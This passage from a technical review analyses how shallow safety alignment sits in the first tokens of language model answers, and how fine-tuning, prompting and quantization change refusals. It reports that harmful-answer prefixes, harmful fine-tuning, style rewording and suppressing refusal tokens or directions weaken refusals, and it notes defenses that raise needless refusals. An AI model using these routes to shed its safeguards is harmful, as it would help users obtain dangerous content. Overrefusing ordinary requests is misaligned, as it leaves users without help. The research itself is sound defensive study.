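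They then show that, at those later positions, the distribution responds only weakly to a change in the model's weights θ:

‖∇θ p(· | x, answer so far)‖ < C √(2ε).

The left side measures how far a small change in the weights can move the probabilities, and C caps how far it can move the logits. If ε is 0.005, the bound is a tenth of C. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO shrink in the same way, so training mostly changes the probabilities at positions before t_c and leaves the later ones close to the base model's.

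The theorem assumes that the base model is almost certain of each later token, which real models are not. Lyu and colleagues measured this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. For Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do, and describe it as a softer version of their assumption. That description seems fair, but at a probability of 0.5, ε is also 0.5 and the bound equals C, which rules out nothing. The theorem also requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the weights can travel in total. This restricts change at every position, which partly explains why the later ones change little.

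An average of 0.5 probably mixes many near-certain tokens with some where several choices are plausible. If so, the signal would fade at the near-certain tokens and stay strong at the others, wherever they occur. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that disagreement in reasoning models jumped at the first word of each new sentence.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, put more weight on position itself. They define the strength of the signal at position t as

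GradMag(t) = ‖ ∂ log p(yₜ | x, y before t) / ∂θ ‖

and give two reasons why it should be larger early on. A later token depends on a longer context, which they say dilutes its gradient. An early token also affects every prediction after it, so the parameters behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a later token contributes mainly to its own.

Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning makes words such as "wait" and "perhaps" appear throughout answers. If lateness alone weakened the signal this much, the ends of those answers should have stayed nearly unchanged. The account based on predictability explains this better, because a base model would give those words a low probability at any position. Some evidence from Qi and colleagues also supports this account. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that conflicted with its safety training, the gradients were largest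 at the first few tokens, which were also the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

The explanations also apply to different kinds of answer. Predictability explains why the later part of a refusal barely changes. For the later part of a harmful answer, the simpler explanation is the lack of examples, because supervised training on refusals never includes harmful answers.

### Tokens that the base model still prefers

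KL divergence gives one number per position and doesn't show which tokens produced it. Bach and colleagues therefore list what they call base-favoured tokens, the vocabulary entries to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does:

Bₜ = { v : p_base(v | x, y before t) > p_aligned(v | x, y before t) }.

These are the entries where the difference used in the PACT score is negative. Bach and colleagues interpret them as signs that safety training was incomplete in those places.

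A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used ordinary instructions and harmful requests whose answers had started badly. In the harmful cases, the number of base-favoured tokens fell from about 45 at the first three positions to 35 from position 15 onwards. In the ordinary cases, it fell from about 30 to 25. In a related test on harmful requests, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5 by the twentieth token.

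These counts are difficult to interpret. Each distribution adds up to 1, so if the two models differ at all, some tokens must be more probable in the base model. A count of 45 presumably covers only a short list of likely tokens, because the full vocabulary of 128,000 entries would give thousands. The count is also highest at the start, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute many base-favoured tokens at the start to competition during training, and later ones to a weak training signal. Both explanations could be right, but then the count alone doesn't show whether training did too much or too little at a position.

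Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, so some of the differences may be unrelated to alignment. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were the end-of-text marker, line breaks, brackets and quotation marks, which seem typical of a model that continues raw text. The count also fell for ordinary instructions, so the concentration at the start is not specific to harmful requests.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether these tokens matter. At each step they found the base-favoured tokens and subtracted a penalty from their logits in the aligned model:

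penalty(v) = α × (logit_base(v) − logit_aligned(v)),

where α sets the strength. Suppose a token has a logit of 4 in the base model and 3 in the aligned model. With α at 2, its logit in the aligned model drops from 3 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty cut harmful completions after a bad start from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks moved by no more than two points. The KL divergence from the base model rose to about 10 at the first positions and was still about 6 at the twentieth.

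This large effect shows that exaggerating the difference between the two models makes the aligned one safer. It doesn't show that line breaks and brackets make the model safe, because the penalty lowers the probability of everything the base model is likely to write, including harmful continuations.

### Retraining only the output layer

If the early differences are simple ones, a small change to the base model should be able to reproduce them. The restyling experiment in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tested this directly with Llama 2. The researchers froze everything except the matrix W in the final layer, which turns the hidden state h into logits, and learned a correction ΔW, so that the logits became

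(W + ΔW) h.

They chose ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the aligned model's distribution, summed over all tokens in the training text. A layer corrected this way can change which token the model picks from a given hidden state, but not how the model computes that hidden state.

Across 100 test samples, the divergence between the base and aligned models was largest over roughly the first ten tokens. The new layer brought it close to zero there, and most of the remaining divergence was later in the answer.

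This fits the earlier finding that restyling was enough for safety but not for mathematics. With the new layer, the 7-billion-weight base model's share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 66% to 0%, the same as for Llama 2 Chat. On grade-school mathematics, the base model solved 3.7% of problems without the new layer and 14.0% with it, while Llama 2 Chat solved 23.0%. In one problem about the price of pastries, the base model with the new layer set out the sum much as the aligned model did, but it added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The aligned model reached the correct $694 by writing a 6 where its base model preferred an 8, a choice that restyling the output would not reliably produce.

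The safety result also implies that the base model's hidden state already separates harmful requests from harmless ones well enough for a single matrix to act on the difference, because the new layer receives only that state. If so, alignment mainly had to connect this existing distinction to the words of a refusal.

Changing only the output layer is sufficient to reproduce the refusals, but this does not show that alignment training stored safety there. The change, ΔW, has about 131 million entries, around 2% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Ordinary alignment training could change every layer, so an engineer who kept the output layer at high precision because of this study could still damage refusals by rounding the layers beneath it.

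### Training that reaches further into an answer

Developers can change how far into an answer alignment extends by changing the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that each combined a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was empty half the time and 1 to 100 tokens long otherwise. No human annotator would write the resulting text, which breaks off in the middle of an instruction to say "I cannot fulfill your request". To keep the model's other behaviour steady, they also included harmless requests paired with its original answers.

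The new model diverged from the base model much more at later positions in harmful answers. When an answer began with 40 harmful tokens, the model continued it harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Both of the main explanations predict this result. The training data now included refusals after a harmful start, and the model gave those refusals a low probability, so the training signal was strong at the positions where it had been weak. A few hundred unusual examples undid much of the shallowness in a finished model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shallowness is inherent in models that write one token at a time.

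In reasoning models, what the reward measures seems to matter a good deal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models to think about the safety of a request before answering it. Another model graded whether the reasoning assessed the risk, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer was useful. The trained model's KL divergence from its starting point stayed high throughout its responses to harmful requests, but stayed low on general tasks.

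The comparison starts from a reasoning model that had not yet had safety training, so it excludes the effects of general chat training, which make the results for Llama 2 and Gemma harder to interpret. The low divergence on general tasks also suggests that safety training did not simply change the model's style everywhere. Part of the sustained divergence could still come from style, because Sun and colleagues taught the model a fixed pattern of assessing, justifying, refusing and redirecting before the reinforcement learning. Following that pattern would raise the divergence even in sentences that do nothing for safety.

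Their benchmark results are better evidence that the reward determines where the change occurs. They also trained a 7-billion-weight model with ordinary GRPO, using a single reward for whether the response was safe. On a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, its answers improved from 71.8% to 98.8% safe, but its reasoning score rose only from 24.6% to 27.3%. With the four-part reward, the answer score was almost the same, at 98.9%, but the reasoning score was 77.9%.

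*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between training methods. Its own method kept the divergence high throughout the reasoning, while in two earlier safety-trained models, STAR-1 and SafeChain, the divergence was low or steadily declined, which the paper calls shallow alignment. SafeChain's divergence may be low because the training did little, since a model that has hardly changed will show low divergence everywhere. In Sun and colleagues' tests at 7 billion weights, SafeChain averaged 49.6% on safety, compared with 44.0% for the untrained model and 82.8% for STAR-1. The two papers also share several authors, so they are not independent confirmations of each other.

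Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short stretch of text settles the rest of the answer and try to choose that stretch. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a line with a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, then its reply. One version of the training rewards the correct decision. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe replies in conversations designed to wear down its refusals rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. The instruction to use the new format accounted for 6.4 points of the increase and training for the rest. But needless refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one set of harmless requests.

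Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instruction. They report that the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This result is less convincing than it sounds, because they scored all the models on a fixed answer that the original chat model had written without the instruction, and that answer contained no assessment or decision. They located the assessment phase from where the decision falls when the model writes its own answer. The curve therefore shows how far the models differ at those positions in a text that neither of them would have written.

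A second experiment avoids this difficulty. Ma and colleagues replaced the model's assessment with a standard one ending in REFUSE, and even the untrained model then replied safely in all 104 test conversations. This repeats the refusal-opening experiment, except that the decisive words come just before the reply instead of at its start. Training also made the text after the decision safer, since the trained models still gave much safer replies than the untrained ones when the researchers wrote in COMPLY instead.

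### What this means for a list of positions to protect

An engineer compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat could reasonably concentrate on the first five or ten positions of its refusals. Those positions would be wrong for a model trained with the method of Ma and colleagues, which writes an assessment of varying length before its decision line. Position is of little use there, so the engineer would have to find the decision by its role in the text. For a model like the one Sun and colleagues trained, there may be no short list of positions to concentrate on.

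High divergence alone is also a poor guide to which positions to protect. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the high-divergence tokens between a model in training and its safer teacher into classes. Safety-related classes, such as words about risk or intent, made up 29.0% of these tokens and 48.3% of the total divergence. The average safety-related token therefore diverged about 2.3 times as much as the others, but more than half of the divergence still came from function words and other tokens with no clear connection to safety. A quantizer that protected every high-divergence position would therefore protect many that have no clear connection to safety.

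Developers can also concentrate the change in a few vocabulary entries rather than at the start of an answer. *SafeSteer* (2026) sums its training loss over only a chosen subset of safety tokens, at every position of the model's sampled answers. The paper describes the updates as strictly confined to that subset. This seems too strong, since all tokens share the same weights and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the other tokens will shift too. But the largest changes in a model trained this way could still involve few vocabulary entries across many positions, and a list of opening positions would miss most of them.

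Recovery training also complicates compression. A model that has learned to stop partway through a harmful answer uses that ability only after it has started one, and a calibration set of Wikipedia text or ordinary refusals contains no such cases. A quantizer tuned on that text could preserve every refusal opening in its tests and still damage the model's ability to recover, which those tests would miss. The loss would matter most if compression also made the openings less stable, because the model would then start harmful answers more often and be less able to stop.

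## Whether the identified tokens produce the safe behaviour

A list of safety tokens or opening positions shows where an aligned model departs from its base model, but not whether those tokens make the model safe. The tokens might cause a refusal, or they might just be the words the model produces once something earlier in the network has determined that it will refuse.

The causal claim is that the tokens are both sufficient and necessary for refusal. They are sufficient if raising their probabilities makes the model refuse when nothing else changes, and necessary if the model can't refuse without them.

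Wang and colleagues begin with a correlation. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, its safety score and the average probability it gave the safety tokens on harmful prompts fell together. We would expect this even if the tokens didn't cause the safe behaviour, because a model that refuses less often will also write "I cannot" less often.

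### Boosting and suppressing the tokens

They then changed the logits directly while a model was writing. In one run they added 5 to the logit of every safety token at every step. In another they set those logits to −10⁹ so the model could never choose the safety tokens. They did the same with random tokens as a control. The table shows attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

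| Change to the logits | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Suppress | 41.5% | 34.0% |

(The paper gives the number of safety tokens as 64 in one sentence and 50 in another.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safety depends strongly on these tokens, and that without them the model fails to refuse using other words. The suppression result hardly supports the claim that the tokens are necessary, since 58.5% of the answers were still not harmful when every safety token was banned.

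The test also seems to have used a base model instead of an aligned one. The paper calls the model "Qwen2.5-7B", its name for the base model. The scores also suggest this, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an attack success rate of only 3.0% on the same benchmark. A base model often repeats the question or goes off topic, and banning "cannot" won't make that kind of answer harmful. So the small effect of suppression is weak evidence either way about what an aligned model needs.

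Suppression looks somewhat more important once we account for JailbreakBench, as run here, seeming to have a ceiling well below 100%. The highest JailbreakBench rate anywhere in the paper is 57.5%, for a model that reached 95.0% on HarmBench, perhaps because the prompts included the harmless requests that come with JailbreakBench. If the ceiling is about 57.5%, suppression removed 8 of a possible 24 points of safety, or a third, which is a real effect, though most of the safe answers remained.

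Boosting had a much larger effect. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any unboosted token by e⁵, or about 148. This would raise the safety tokens' combined probability at a given step from 1% to 60%, or from 5% to 89%. The list includes the comma, "or", "can" and "but", which are common in any prose, so the boost would keep steering the model towards the same few words. The model may have written fluent refusals, or it may have repeated "I cannot, but I cannot" until it reached the length limit, which would also count as safe.

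The paper doesn't report how the boosted model answered harmless requests, and I would not assume that it answered them well.

The boost is the same for every request, so "cannot" gains as much when the user wants a recipe as when the user wants a weapon. Any ability to tell the two apart would have to come from the base model's logits. The result supports the claim that these tokens are enough to stop harmful answers, but it does not show that they are enough for useful and selective refusal.

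The random-token control is also weak. If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, most would have been so improbable that multiplying their odds by 148 made no difference. Boosting 50 common words unrelated to refusal, such as "the" and "of", would show how much of the drop comes from disrupting the text.

A fair test of whether the tokens are necessary for refusal would suppress them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even then, the model might refuse with "Sorry" or "That would be illegal", so suppressing a fixed list tests the role of particular words better than it tests the choice to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals weaken when a model must answer with a single letter. That format prevents the model from answering "I cannot", but it also changes what the user is asking for, so the missing words may not fully explain the effect.

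### Holding the tokens steady during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a more realistic test, because the model must still produce usable answers. Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for their own tasks, and a few hundred harmful examples in the data can remove its refusals. PACT is designed to prevent this by penalising changes to the safety tokens.

At each position, Wang and colleagues take the original aligned model's probability for each of the 50 tokens, multiply it by the token's score d(v), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

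target(v) = p_original(v) × d(v) / Σ p_original(u) × d(u),

where the sum runs over the 50 tokens. The penalty is the KL divergence of this target from the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens. They multiply it by 3 and add it to the ordinary training loss.

The scores enter only the target, so the target differs from the original model's probabilities. Suppose the list has just two tokens, "I" and the comma, the original model gives them 60% and 40%, and "I" has three times the comma's score. The target is then 82% to 18%, so training pushes the model to give "I" a higher probability than it did at the start. This might help explain why PACT left some models safer than their originals.

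The original model also has a weakness as a source of targets. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the original model has to read the beginning of that answer, and a shallowly aligned model gives refusal words a low probability once a harmful answer is under way. PACT therefore computes a second set of logits with the user's request removed and mixes the two sets. The share of the second set is

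c = σ(I_fine-tuned − I_no request),

where σ is the logistic function and I is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability within the list. A model that is sure of its refusal needs few tokens to reach 90%. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so c stays between 27% and 73%, and it fades after the first several positions.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 examples of news classification and 500 harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 7.0% to 95.0%. With PACT, the rate was 13.5%, and accuracy on the task was 89.1%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. PACT did less well when the task was mathematics, with an attack success rate of 29.5%. But for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics task, PACT lowered the rate to 0.0%, from 9.5% before any fine-tuning.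 Training with PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times the memory.

These results are good, but the ablations make it doubtful that they come mostly from the short list of tokens. In the news task results below, each row adds one component to the row above it.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT attack success | HarmBench attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 36.7% | 73.0% | 89.3% |
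| Safety tokens only | 25.9% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Tokens weighted by score | 18.9% | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Logits without the request mixed in | 6.7% | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Mixing fades later in the answer | 5.8% | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered the HarmBench rate by 4 points, while mixing in logits computed without the request lowered it by 41 points. No row combines those logits with a penalty over the whole vocabulary, so we can't tell whether the method needs a token list.

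Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a much shorter list. They pick "I", "cannot" and "can't" by hand from typical refusals, then penalise any change in the logits of the chosen words:

penalty = λ × average over positions of Σ (original logit − new logit)².

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 very harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 0.0% to 62.3%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With the penalty on "I" alone, the rate stayed at 0.0%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rate rose from 12.7% to 47.3% without a penalty and to 13.5% with a penalty on "I". It fell to 7.7% with a penalty on "cannot" and to 4.0% with a penalty on both.

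It is odd that this works so well. Only differences between logits matter, so a model could keep the logit of "I" unchanged, raise the logit of "Sure" by 10, and stop refusing without any penalty. All the logits come from the same hidden state, which is probably why this didn't happen. Keeping one logit fixed at every position restricts how the hidden state can change, and that restricts the other logits too.

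The token penalty may work partly by restraining training in general. Bach and Tran also fine-tuned on harmless commonsense questions, and with the largest LoRA matrices they tried, average accuracy was 70.8% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. Preserving refusals shouldn't make a model better at commonsense questions, but steadier training could. Applying the penalty to an unrelated word such as "the" would help separate the two effects. Bach and Tran say that constraints on tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety.

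*Token-Level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* looks for the important tokens in the training data instead. It scores each training token by the difference between its loss under a model with degraded safety and its loss under a model tuned for usefulness, then removes the risky tokens. These tokens train a model to comply, so a list of refusal words would leave them out.

### Letting a small aligned model supply the tokens

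A fixed list of tokens doesn't change with context. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) avoids this problem by having a small aligned model supply some of the words while a large base model writes the rest.

The base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold γ. The small model then adds one word, and the base model continues. Suppose γ is 0.4 and the base model's most likely opening is "Sure" at 25%. The small model supplies "I'm" instead, and the base model might continue with "sorry" at 70%, which is above the threshold.

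The rule depends on base models being uncertain where alignment changes the choice of token. Fei and colleagues checked this with Llama 2 70B on grade-school mathematics. More than 80% of the positions that Lin and colleagues would call shifted fell below a threshold of 0.5, although only 11% of all positions did. Small and large aligned models also tend to rank similar words highly at these positions. On varied instructions, the large Llama 2 Chat model's top token was among the small one's top three at about 70% of them, though the figure for the OLMo family of models was only 47%.

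Across 11 benchmarks, Llama 2 70B alone averaged 33.8% and the 7-billion-weight chat model alone averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the 56.7% of Llama 2 70B Chat. Google's Gemma 2 27B rose from 12.4% to 70.3% when combined with a 2-billion-weight aligned model, compared with 74.4% for its own aligned version. The small model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens.

Fei and colleagues report that nudging also made the base models much safer on harmful prompts. This result is more informative than the boosting test because the same procedure also produced good answers to ordinary questions. Evidently, a few well-placed tokens can be enough to produce an answer that is both safe and useful.

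The small model, however, has had full safety training, and its whole network is used to compute the words it contributes. Those words already reflect its assessment of the request. Fei and colleagues warn that a small harmful model could steer a large one in the same way.

The threshold rule could also fail on harmful requests, where it matters most. If the base model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.45 as the first word, a threshold of 0.4 would accept it, and the small model would not influence the opening. A threshold above 0.45 would leave this choice to the small model, but the small model would also write more of the rest of the response.

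### Getting refusals from a prompt

Lin and colleagues got base models to refuse without training them or editing their logits. Their prompt, called URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and consists of general instructions for a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three sample questions with carefully styled answers. One of the questions is how to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer expresses sympathy, declines to help and suggests better options.

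ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 when given only the question, 4.29 with URIAL's three-example prompt and 4.97 with an eight-example version. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 5.00. The base model scored only 1.97 with ordinary examples that lacked URIAL's styling and instructions, so the improvement didn't come merely from showing it the question-and-answer format. Mistral 7B scored 4.92 with URIAL's three-example prompt, above the 4.75 of its own instruction-tuned version.

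Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 with only one example, about renewable energy, in its prompt. The prompt included no sample refusal, so the general instructions must have accounted for most of the score. Lin and colleagues ran this model and its chat version in 4-bit form, and the chat version still scored 5.00. That is mildly encouraging for compression, although they had no 16-bit version for comparison.

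A model can score high on safety while needlessly refusing harmless questions. With eight examples instead of three, Llama 2 7B became safer, but its helpfulness score fell from 4.22 to 4.08. When Fei and colleagues tried the three-example prompt on OLMo, the model refused harmless questions as unsafe and got none right on a test about whether a coin ends up heads or tails. The same prompt had produced balanced behaviour in another base model, so its effect must depend on what each model learned in pre-training.

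Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) tested how closely a prompted base model can match the answers of its aligned version in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They used open-ended questions, including controversial ones, and measured the overlap between the sets of words in two answers. The best prompts contained similar questions with the aligned model's answers, plus a short summary of the aligned model's answer to the question being asked. With these prompts, base Llama 2's overlap with the chat model was 0.33 on one set of questions, while two answers from the chat model overlapped by 0.34 on average. On the other set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

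Lake and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment brings out behaviour the base model already has. That seems plausible for ordinary answers, though the comparison favours the base model. It appears to compare the best of five attempts with an average, and the summary reveals much of the content. They did not study refusals, where the summary would help much more because it would include the fact that the assistant declined, which the base model would otherwise need to work out.

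### Style and safety affect each other

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that style and safety interfere with each other, so a developer may not be able to adjust safety separately as one more matter of style. Lin and colleagues' classification could suggest otherwise, because they count refusal words among the stylistic tokens.

One study split 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks into a style phrase, such as "create a list of", and a harmful core. Of 36 aligned models, 32 had a higher attack success rate on the full requests than on the cores alone. Part of this difference may come from the method. Removing "create a list of" often leaves only a noun phrase, and a model can respond to the name of a weapon with a harmless description.

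A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems. Each model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for the kind of text it was trained on. Adding a small number of refusals in the same style to the training data largely prevented this.

The harmless training data contained no refusal words and was not intended to change them. Training the model to begin lists still made it less likely to refuse when a request asked for a list. A set of safety tokens drawn from plainly worded harmful questions may therefore miss the choice between "I" and "Here" that determines how the model answers a differently worded request.

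### From output tokens to the weights behind them

The successful interventions all show that a modest change to a model's words can make its answers safer, but none shows where in an aligned model the ability to refuse is located. Wang and colleagues added 5 to the logits after the network had computed them, so their result doesn't show which weights normally raise those logits. Lin and colleagues obtained refusals with a prompt, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. The output-layer correction in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* had much the same effect, so similar changes in the output can have very different causes inside the model.

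The arithmetic of a single logit shows why. The gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" is

(w_Sorry − w_Sure) · h,

where each w is the row of the output layer for that token and h is the hidden state. Every layer of the network adds something to h. Suppose alignment widens the gap by 4 in a model with 32 layers. One layer might contribute all 4, or each of the 32 might contribute 0.125. The output probabilities would be the same either way.

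Something more compact than a whole network may still control refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from the hidden states disables most refusals, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that other components of refusal remain afterwards. But a direction is a pattern in the activations, and many weights in many layers may help produce it.

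The safety tokens are therefore more useful for checking a compressed model than for deciding how to compress it, but the result of the check depends on the prompts. Two compressed models could give "I cannot" the same probability on every calibration prompt and still differ when a user writes the same request as a poem, because each model has to recognise the request in a new form even though the words of the refusal are the same.

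## How rounding the weights can change a token choice

The refusal-opening experiments show that the first few words of an answer can determine how it continues. Quantization affects those words only indirectly. It changes billions of weights by small amounts, and the resulting errors have to pass through the whole network before they can change an opening "Sorry" to "Sure".

### From a rounded weight to a logit gap

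Rounding with a scale of 0.1, as in the earlier example, moves a weight inside the grid's range by at most 0.05. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, their standard deviation is 0.1/√12, or about 0.029. Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, the errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 0.029 × 64 = 1.9. If the weights themselves have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correct output is typically about 16 in size, so the error is around 12%.

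The next layer receives these slightly wrong values and adds rounding errors of its own. By the end, the hidden state is h + δ instead of h, and the logit gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" changes by

(w_Sorry − w_Sure) · δ,

where each w is again a token's row in the output layer. If the quantizer rounds the output layer too, errors in those two rows also change the gap. An error that takes 1 from "Sorry" and gives 1 to "Sure" closes a gap of 2.

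Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. If a is the original choice, greedy decoding switches to another token when, for at least one token v,

error(v) − error(a) > logit(a) − logit(v).

TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, gave different answers to 59 of 100 mathematics problems when run in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round slightly differently. The error in the hidden state was about the same size whether the answers diverged (1.02) or agreed (1.14). But the gap between the top two logits was 0.039 where the answers diverged and 5.73 at the comparison points where they agreed. Errors this small could change the top token only when the two logits were nearly tied. Rounding to 4 bits makes much larger errors, which can change the top token even when the gap is wider.

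Rounding to 8 bits also changes where most of the error arises. In the 16-bit comparison, recomputing only the output layer at higher precision when the top tokens were nearly tied raised the share of identical answers by 22 percentage points. When Du and colleagues rounded every linear layer to 8-bit floating point, the same fix raised it by 1 point, because most of the error came from the layers below the output layer.

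### How wide a gap survives

A simple model treats the change in the gap as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A gap of m then flips with probability

Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Gap before rounding | Odds of the top token over its rival | Flips if σ = 1 | Flips if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 31% | 40% |
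| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.1% | 7% |

Doubling the noise barely changes the chance of a flip when the top two tokens are almost tied, but it makes a flip about 50 times as likely when the gap between them is 3. A refusal that looks secure at one level of compression may therefore not be secure when the model is compressed further.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, checked this curve on W4A4 versions of two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. Such models start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions out of order. The researchers ran a full-precision copy of each model on the same partial answers to see which choices rounding had changed. With σ fitted to the data, the curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for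 Dream. Where the gap was below 0.1, rounding changed 47% of LLaDA's choices and 51% of Dream's.

The assumption that the error has mean zero holds less well for wider gaps. With a quantization method called QuaRot, the gap between LLaDA's top two tokens shrank by 26% on average. Xu and colleagues explain that noise tends to lower the top token's score and raise the score of whichever of its many rivals gets the most favorable error. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 1, shrinking a gap of 3 by 26%, to 2.22, raises the chance of a flip from 0.1% to 1.3%.

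*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found a different pattern in a small model that chooses between fixed options. Rounding its weights lowered every gap by roughly the same amount, 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, and this constant loss predicted flip rates to within 1.3 points. A constant loss of 1.23 would make most gaps of 0.5 negative, whereas a proportional loss would leave even small gaps positive. Chat models could follow either pattern, so an engineer would need to measure the gaps both before and after rounding.

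If the model samples its tokens, narrowing the gap matters even when the order doesn't flip. With only two candidates, the lower-scoring token has a 4.7% probability at a gap of 3 and 9.8% at a gap of 2.22, so about twice as many answers would start with the wrong token.

In reasoning models, the token choices most vulnerable to rounding seem to include some that training changed. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a model's uncertainty about the next token and the KL divergence that quantization causes at that position. Words such as "Wait", which also distinguished reasoning models from their base models, were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as at confident ones.

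### Why the first flip matters most

Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens, with a gap of 3 at the first and 2 at each of the others. With σ = 1, rounding would change about one of the 49 later tokens on average, perhaps "help" to "assist", and would change the first token about once in 700 refusals. Changing the first token matters far more because, as Qi and colleagues found, a shallowly aligned model tends to continue whatever kind of answer it has started.

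The effect of changing a token choice also depends on which token replaces the original. If "Sorry" is only slightly more probable than "Unfortunately", switching to the second probably still leads to a refusal. The gap that matters for safety is between the most probable opening that refuses and the most probable opening that complies, which may rank much lower.

Du and colleagues' results show that changed tokens can affect correctness more on some tasks than on others. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the two 16-bit formats produced the same text on only 26.2% of programming problems, but both programs passed or both failed on 97.6%. On grade-school mathematics, 19% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

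An experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to showing that a few uncertain choices cause the damage. Their decoder normally writes every token whose probability exceeds 90%. If no token qualifies, it must write the most probable one. On LLaDA, these forced choices were 16.5% of the total but accounted for 97.1% of the lasting token changes. When the researchers replaced only the forced choices with those of the full-precision model, 30 of the 33 answers that quantization had made wrong became correct again.

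In one answer that quantization spoiled, the full-precision model left a blank line before working through a subtraction step by step. The quantized model wrote an equals sign first, which committed it to doing an addition without writing out the steps, and it got 7,277 instead of 6,277. Neither choice was wrong in itself. A refusal could fail the same way if the model chose an opening that looks neutral but leads into a direct answer.

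### Refusals with thin margins

All this matters little if aligned models choose their refusals by wide margins. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that the margins aren't always wide. Four aligned models with 7 to 12 billion weights each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests. If partial help counts as refusal, the average falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

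We can learn little about rounding from most of those changes. If the logit for "Sure" is 3 below the logit for "Sorry" and the temperature is 1, five samples will include at least one "Sure" about 22% of the time. Rounding noise in that gap with a standard deviation of 1 would put "Sure" ahead only 0.1% of the time.

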